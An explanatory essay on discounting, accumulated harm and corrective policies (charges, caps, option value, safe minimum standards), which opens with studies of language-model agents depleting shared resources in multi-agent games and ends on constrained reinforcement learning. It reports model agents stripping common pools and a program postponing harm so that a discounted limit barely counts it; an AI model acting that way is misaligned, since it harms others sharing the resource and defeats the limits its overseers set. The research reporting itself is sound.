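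Cooperation often broke down when Borah let one agent choose last and take as much as it liked. With GPT-5, the shared pool never collapsed when the agents were equals, but it collapsed in every run with such a "king". Foresight alone evidently does not protect a shared pool when one agent can take what the others have saved.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared language models with people in a game about picking apples that grow back. Groups of models stripped the trees in fewer than 250 steps. Groups of people kept the trees bearing apples for 1,000 steps, even though the apples grew back more slowly in their game. The people tended to leave at least one apple on each tree.

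In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models on a harder version of GovSim, in which each of the five fishers starved if they had less than seven tons a month. When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of groups got through twelve months without a death. Among groups that could pass binding rules, 75% did, though the difference could be due to chance.

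Rehm's second version tests foresight more directly. The lake shrinks over time, and its total yield is just enough to feed everyone if the fishers save the early surplus. Only 5% of groups succeeded, with or without rules. But that version leaves no room for error, so even a group that understood the danger could fail because of one bad month. In a third version, the lake can't feed five fishers however carefully they fish. Letting the models reason longer in this version raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and every success involved reducing the number of members.

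### Behaving like an impatient planner

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with planners with known discount factors. Four copies of a model act as households that share a store of electricity. The store refills fastest when it is half full, like the whale populations in Clark's analysis. Each household is instructed to keep its own power supply going for as long as the run lasts. The households can't communicate, and they don't know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

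The researchers kept demand at 11 units a round and varied how fast the store refilled. When it could supply at least 11 units a round, all three models preserved it almost perfectly. When it could supply at most 9.17, the models emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, although the households could have avoided this by using less. At least 93% of the resulting shortage, which the households had to cover with grid power, came in the second half of the run.

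For comparison, the researchers calculated what self-interested households would do if they planned ahead with a fixed discount factor. Such households preserve the store with a factor of 0.95 per round but empty it with a factor of 0.90, much as the models did. Overall, the models' results resembled those of households with factors of about 0.90 to 0.92, or discount rates of roughly 9% to 11% a round, although nobody had told the models to discount.

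A single planner acting for all four households preserves the store even with a discount factor of 0.90. Depletion at that factor therefore requires both impatience and households that ignore the harm they do to one another, as the whalers did when they had no owner to answer to.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim to have found a discount factor inside the models, which may instead have misunderstood how the store refills, planned badly or failed to coordinate. More reasoning greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite but made no clear difference for the other two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4.3. These are not the strongest models of late 2026, so the results do not show that language models in general can't manage such a store.

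The experiment shows that a test of single decisions would have missed the problem, because a household that draws power on a cold night is doing nothing wrong. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make a similar argument about people who use chatbots. Each reply to someone who feels betrayed may be kind and reasonable, but months of such replies may make it harder for them to see any other side of the quarrel. The researchers suggest investigating this possibility, which they have not observed. A test would need to vary how chatbots respond to randomly chosen users, perhaps for more than a year, and keep track of those who stop using them.

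## Prices, caps and preserved options as corrections

A longer trial can reveal slow damage, but the planner still has to choose a remedy, and the right one depends on what went wrong. A declining discount rate gives the far future more weight, a resolution to stop helps a planner that gradually exceeds its own limits, and the Bayesian correction shrinks estimates that are probably too high. None of these helps much if the calculation omits the damage, or if the planner commits itself before it can learn how large the damage is.

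### Charging for the harm

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging polluters for the harm they cause. His idea dominated economists' thinking about pollution for about the next fifty years, according to Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*. When the harm comes from an accumulated stock, the right charge is the shadow price, because it covers all the later damage from adding one more unit.

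Suppose a firm keeps the benefits of the acts in the running example, while its neighbours bear each act's permanent harm of 1 a year. Some acts bring a benefit of 20 and others 10. With no charge, the firm carries out all of them. At a discount rate of 7%, the shadow price is 14.3, so a firm that has to pay it drops the acts that bring 10 and continues with those that bring 20. At 3%, the price is 33.3 and the firm stops altogether.

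Charging the shadow price therefore adds the harm that was left out but does not change the discount weights. A government that discounts at 7% and charges 14.3 for every act has corrected the externality by its own standard, but if it acts every year, the harm still reaches 100 a year after a century.

Whether the neighbours are compensated depends on how the government uses the money. If it puts each payment of 14.3 into a fund that earns 7%, the fund can pay them 1 a year for ever, which equals the harm from one act. After a hundred acts the fund holds about 1,429 and pays out 100 a year. The neighbours then lose nothing, provided money can make up for the harm. If the fund earns only 3%, it can pay them 43 a year. If the government spends the money on something else, as it usually would, they get nothing.

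The charge also has to rise with the damage. If the yearly harm is the square of the number of acts, the charge has to increase from 14.3 for the first act to 42.9 for the second. If the government leaves it at 14.3, the firm will continue.

A planner can also set the wrong price by overlooking part of a stock's value. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, points out that wild species hold genetic information that people may need later. Wheat in the American Northwest loses its resistance to rust, a fungal disease, within about five years, and breeders need wild varieties to develop new strains. If the planner leaves this value out, the charge for destroying a wild population will be too low.

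### A cap on the stock

Someone who rejects the 7% weights can limit the harm directly. If yearly harm is capped at 20 units, the planner in the running example can act in years 0 to 19. By year 20 those twenty acts cause 20 units of harm a year, so the planner has to stop, whatever its discount rate.

The cap limits the harm without ending it. The benefits stop in year 20, but the harm of 20 a year continues, and the undiscounted total turns negative in year 30. By year 100 it is −1,410, compared with −3,030 if nobody had stopped the acts.

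A cap of exactly 20 is hard to justify by adding up harms and benefits. Each act does the same harm, so the twenty-first is no worse than the first. The planner would want no cap at discount rates above 5% and a cap of zero at rates below 5%. At 7%, the whole series has a present value of 87, and the cap gives up about 23 of that. At 3%, the twenty acts the cap allows do net damage of about 204.

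A cap between these extremes makes more sense if damage jumps at some point. Suppose the twenty-first act turns a lake toxic and raises the yearly harm from 20 to 100. That act adds 80 of harm a year for a one-off benefit of 20, so its harm outweighs its benefit at any discount rate below 400%. Planners who use very different discount rates can therefore agree on a cap of twenty acts, as long as they agree on which act would turn the lake toxic.

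The other way to defend a cap is to appeal to people's rights. Tarsney argues that climate policy mainly prevents serious harms, such as droughts and heatwaves, rather than giving benefits to future people. A country may have no duty to send famine relief abroad, but it must not cause a famine abroad for its own economic gain. If he is right, a government shouldn't treat such harm as one more cost to weigh against its citizens' income. That is a reason to have a cap, though it doesn't settle how many tonnes of carbon dioxide the cap should allow.

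A carbon budget is a cap on the total carbon dioxide that people may still emit. Warming depends mainly on the total emitted so far, and each trillion tonnes adds roughly 0.5°C. Governments willing to accept another 0.5°C can therefore allow about a trillion tonnes more, or 25 years of emissions at around 40 billion tonnes a year. If they will accept only 0.3°C, they can allow about 600 billion tonnes, or 15 years. An annual limit of 40 billion tonnes would not cap warming, because total emissions could keep growing indefinitely.

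Converting a temperature limit into a cap on tonnes of emissions requires no discount rate. But people have to choose the limit, and that choice involves the same disagreements about risk and later generations that make the discount rate controversial.

Discounting also leads planners to use up most of the budget early. If a cut in emissions costs 100 whenever it is made, then at a discount rate of 7%, making it in thirty years costs only 13 in today's terms. A planner will therefore leave the steepest cuts to its successors, who may raise the cap instead. The Soviet commission that forecast the Aral Sea's level in 1975 similarly assumed that its successors would use less water.

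### When a limit beats a price

If a planner knows all the costs and benefits, it can usually get the same result with a charge or a limit. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares how well the two work when the planner is unsure what compliance will cost firms. A charge sets what firms will pay to avoid the last tonne of pollution but leaves the planner unsure how much they will emit, while a limit sets how much they will emit but leaves the cost to them uncertain.

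Suppose the planner's best guess is that firms should clean up 10 tonnes, where one more tonne costs 10 and brings a benefit of 10. Each further tonne costs 1 more than the one before. The planner's estimate of the cost per tonne is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, and only the firms know which. Under a limit, they clean up 10 tonnes either way. Under a charge of 10 per tonne, they clean up until the next tonne would cost more than 10, so they stop at 8 tonnes if costs are higher than estimated and at 12 if they are lower.

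The better method depends on how fast the benefit of cleaning up falls from one tonne to the next. If it falls by only 0.1 per tonne, missing the target by 2 tonnes hardly matters, and it pays to clean up more when that is cheap. The charge is then better by 1.8 on average. If the benefit falls by 3 per tonne, missing the target is costly, and the limit is better by 4. Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a charge over a limit is

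Δ = σ² × (c − b)/(2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about the cost per tonne (4 in the example), c is how much that cost rises with each further tonne, and b is how much the benefit per tonne falls. The formula is exact when costs and benefits change at a steady rate, and approximate otherwise. A limit is better when b is larger than c. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't affect which method is better if it is unrelated to the costs, because it hurts both methods equally.

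Weitzman's examples of a large b include pollution that is about to make a river unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. If the government offered a price for flights and too few planes came, it would be disastrous. A charge works better when many firms have different and independent costs, because the firms with low costs then do most of the cleanup. Separate limits for each firm would not achieve this unless the firms could trade permits.

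Weitzman also warned that a charge can fail badly when c is close to zero, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large change in what firms do. The running example is an extreme case because the planner always gives up exactly 20 by refusing an act. A charge of 19.9 therefore allows an act every year, and a charge of 20.1 allows none. No constant charge will produce exactly twenty acts, but a cap will.

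For carbon dioxide, Weitzman reported in 2018 that research on stock pollutants strongly favours charges. The emissions of five or ten years are a tiny part of the stock that does the damage, so the benefit of cutting one more tonne hardly changes during that time. This argument is compatible with carbon budgets, which concern longer periods. Missing a target by a few per cent for five years does little harm if governments then adjust the charge, but missing it in the same direction for fifty years adds a great deal to the stock. The case for a charge is weaker near a threshold, where a small addition to the stock can do a lot of damage.

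Planners can combine a charge with a cap. Weitzman notes that a charge with upper and lower limits on the quantity must do at least as well as either method alone, since a planner can set the limits so that one part has no effect. In the running example, a charge of 14.3 would screen out the acts that bring only 10, and a cap would stop the others after twenty.

Another combination lets firms save unused permits for later or borrow from future years. In Weitzman's two-period model, either a fixed charge or a fixed limit for each period always does at least as well. But he left out damage that depends on accumulated pollution, so the result doesn't show that a carbon budget should have a separate limit for every year.

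### Waiting to learn

A planner can put the right price on the expected harm and still act too soon. Suppose the act in the running example is a project that the planner can carry out only once, either this year or next. Its permanent harm is equally likely to be 0 or 2 a year, and researchers will find out which within a year. The expected harm is still 1 a year, so at a discount rate of 7% the project has an expected value of 5.7.

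A planner that waits will go ahead only if the harm is zero, because a harm of 2 a year has a present value of 28.6, more than the benefit of 20.

| Choice | Value if the harm is 0 | Value if the harm is 2 a year | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 | −8.6 | 5.7 |
| Act next year whatever happens | 18.7 | −8.0 | 5.3 |
| Wait, learn and then decide | 18.7 | 0 | 9.3 |

Waiting to learn is better by 3.6, even though the project looks worthwhile today and the planner doesn't dislike risk. Economists call the difference of 4.0 between the last two rows the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes it as the value of learning once the planner has decided to postpone.

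Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), using the example of a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often. Their mistake is to average the outcomes and then pick the best option, instead of finding the best option for each outcome and then averaging the results.

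Learning can also make a project worthwhile. At a discount rate of 3%, acting now has an expected value of −13.3, so a planner that compares only "now" with "never" will permanently reject the project. Waiting to learn is worth 9.7, because the project has an even chance of doing no harm.

### When learning is no reason to wait

An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If researchers have no way to measure the harm, a year's delay only postpones the benefit.

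The news must also be able to change the decision. Suppose the harm in the last example is either 0.8 or 1.2 a year. At a discount rate of 7%, its present value is 11.4 or 17.1, so the project passes either way and the planner gains nothing by waiting to find out which.

The loss from delay can also outweigh the benefit. In one of Traeger's examples, an investor can pay 1 for an asset that will be worth either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Buying now has an expected profit of 1. Waiting a period and buying only if the asset is worth 4 has an expected profit of 1.5 times the discount factor, so waiting is better only if the discount factor is above two thirds. In the project with an unknown harm, waiting is no longer better once the discount rate reaches about 9.2%.

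Waiting has no advantage, either, if acting now leaves next year's choice unchanged. In the original running example, the planner can act every year. If the harm is uncertain and researchers will measure it anyway, this year's act is still worth 5.7, and the planner remains free to refuse next year. The act is irreversible, but it does not use up a later opportunity. If damage is convex, acting now does change next year's choice, because it makes next year's act more harmful.

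Sometimes planners can learn the effects of an action only by taking it. Fisher accepts that developing part of a wild area might show what development would do to the rest, provided the part is small enough to leave the rest unharmed. He thinks this rarely applies when the uncertainty is about the value of wild species, because people learn about that from research, not from clearing land. Otherwise, he writes, planners would repeat the Vietnam-era argument that a village had to be destroyed to save it.

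Doing nothing can be irreversible too. If a government waits for better evidence before requiring filters on power plants, it avoids the cost of equipment that may prove unnecessary, but lasting pollution accumulates in the meantime. Waiting is not automatically the cautious choice, because the harm from that pollution may outweigh the money saved.

The 1974 results covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits proportional to the investment. Other cases are more complicated. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) considered how much of a possibly toxic substance people should use while scientists study it. They found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies cutting back earlier only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Risk aversion is how strongly people dislike risk, and prudence is how strongly they respond to it by saving more. If η in the Ramsey rule is constant, it must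 be below 1 to meet this condition. People with a higher η expect better information to make their future easier, so they use some of that gain now.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may favour flexibility even when η is higher. They accept an exception for people who strongly prefer steady consumption. Such people may save less today if they expect to learn about the return on their savings before their next savings decision, even though saving more would leave them more options. Narain and colleagues consider this a special case because planners usually just add up an investment's discounted benefits.

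### The safe minimum standard

Calculating an option value requires probabilities, which may not be available for a species that biologists have barely studied. In a 1952 book on conservation, the economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard for such cases. Planners would look for the cheapest way to keep a renewable resource out of its "critical zone", where depletion becomes too expensive to reverse.

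Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, explain that most economists now use Richard Bishop's 1978 version, in which society adopts the standard unless the social costs of doing so are unacceptably large. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires evidence that a species is worth more than the profit from destroying it, while Bishop's rule protects the species unless someone shows that protection costs too much.

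In the imaginary whale example, suppose biologists think the population may be unable to recover below about 12,000, and a government sets the standard at 15,000 to be safe. Without that standard, an owner with free capture and a discount rate of 8% would kill every whale. The last 15,000 could provide a catch of about 1,020 a year, which at 8% has the same present value as 12,750 whales today. Keeping the population at 15,000 therefore costs the owner the value of 2,250 whales.

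Bishop's rule doesn't define when that cost is unacceptable. If "unacceptable" means larger than the benefit of saving the whales, the government has to estimate that benefit, which is the calculation the standard was supposed to avoid. If it means something else, someone has to choose a figure. Seidl and Tisdell conclude that traditional cost-benefit analysis cannot define the term precisely, because its meaning depends on social values and institutions as well as prices. They suggest settling the meaning through public discussion.

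The standard is still useful despite that objection, because a government that refuses to pay 2,250 whales' worth has to say so openly, whereas an omitted benefit can disappear from a calculation unnoticed. But a vague exception gives little protection against repeated small losses. If officials let each developer destroy a little more habitat because stopping that one project would cost too much, the combined losses can pass through the critical zone.

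Even the original standard depends on judgement. Ciriacy-Wantrup thought that whether people can afford to reverse a loss depends on technology, social institutions and what they want. He preferred to define the standard by conservation practices instead of a single number, because planners often can't locate the critical zone exactly. For instance, a whaling authority could close the breeding grounds without knowing whether the critical zone begins at 12,000 or 14,000 whales.

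### Maximising under a limit

Computer scientists build caps into programs with constrained Markov decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a program chooses an action in each situation, and the situation and action determine the chances of what happens next. The constrained version adds a limit on harm. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the program maximises expected total reward,

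R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

while keeping expected total harm at or below a limit d:

C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ≤ d

Here γ is the discount factor, and R and C are the reward and harm at each step. The limit prevents a program from causing extra harm to gain extra reward. If the harm were subtracted from the reward instead, a large enough reward could justify any amount of harm.

Many methods enforce such a limit by penalizing the program for each unit of harm and raising the penalty until the program complies. In the running example, at a discount rate of 7%, an act is worth 20 and adds 14.3 to total discounted harm, so the program drops no acts until the penalty reaches 1.4 per unit of discounted harm.

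### Late damage under a discounted limit

In the standard form, γ shrinks later harm as well as later reward, so the limit has the same problem it was meant to solve. Suppose designers want to stop the running example after twenty acts. They calculate that acting in years 0 to 19 causes harm totaling 162 when discounted at 7%, so they set the limit at 162.

| Policy | Total discounted harm at 7% | Yearly harm in year 100 |
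|---|---|---|
| Act in years 0 to 19, then stop | 162 | 20 |
| Do nothing for five years, then act every year for ever | 156 | 95 |
| Act every year for ever | 218 | 100 |

The second policy meets the limit even though its yearly harm passes 20 in year 26 and never stops growing. With a limit of 219, the program could act every year from the start.

Whether a program delays depends on how it discounts rewards. If it discounts them at 7%, the second policy earns slightly less than the first, 218 compared with 227. But *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a popular version in which harm has its own discount factor. If the program discounts harm at 7% and rewards at 3%, the second policy earns 592 and the first only 306. The program can then earn much more by postponing its acts until their harm hardly counts.

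*ACPO* (2023), which introduces a training method for limits on average harm, also warns that discounted limits encourage programs to find behaviour that is safe in the short term but not in the long term.

Another option is to limit the average harm per step over an endless future. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) defines this limit alongside the discounted version. In the running example, an average limit of 20 allows exactly twenty acts, whenever they happen. But harm that eventually ends doesn't affect the average. A disaster that causes a million units of harm in the first year and none afterward has a long-run average of zero.

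Designers could also limit total undiscounted harm. That works for harms that end, but a permanent harm of 1 a year adds up to infinity, so a single act that caused one would exceed any limit. In the running example, the simplest solution is to limit the expected harm in each year to 20.

Even then, a limit on expected harm allows a 1% chance of a harm of 2,000. To rule that out, designers have to apply the limit to every possible run. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* notes that its method cannot enforce an exact budget in each run unless the program is given the harm accumulated so far. The simulated bricklayers had a similar problem because they could not observe how much of the past five years they had spent laying blocks.
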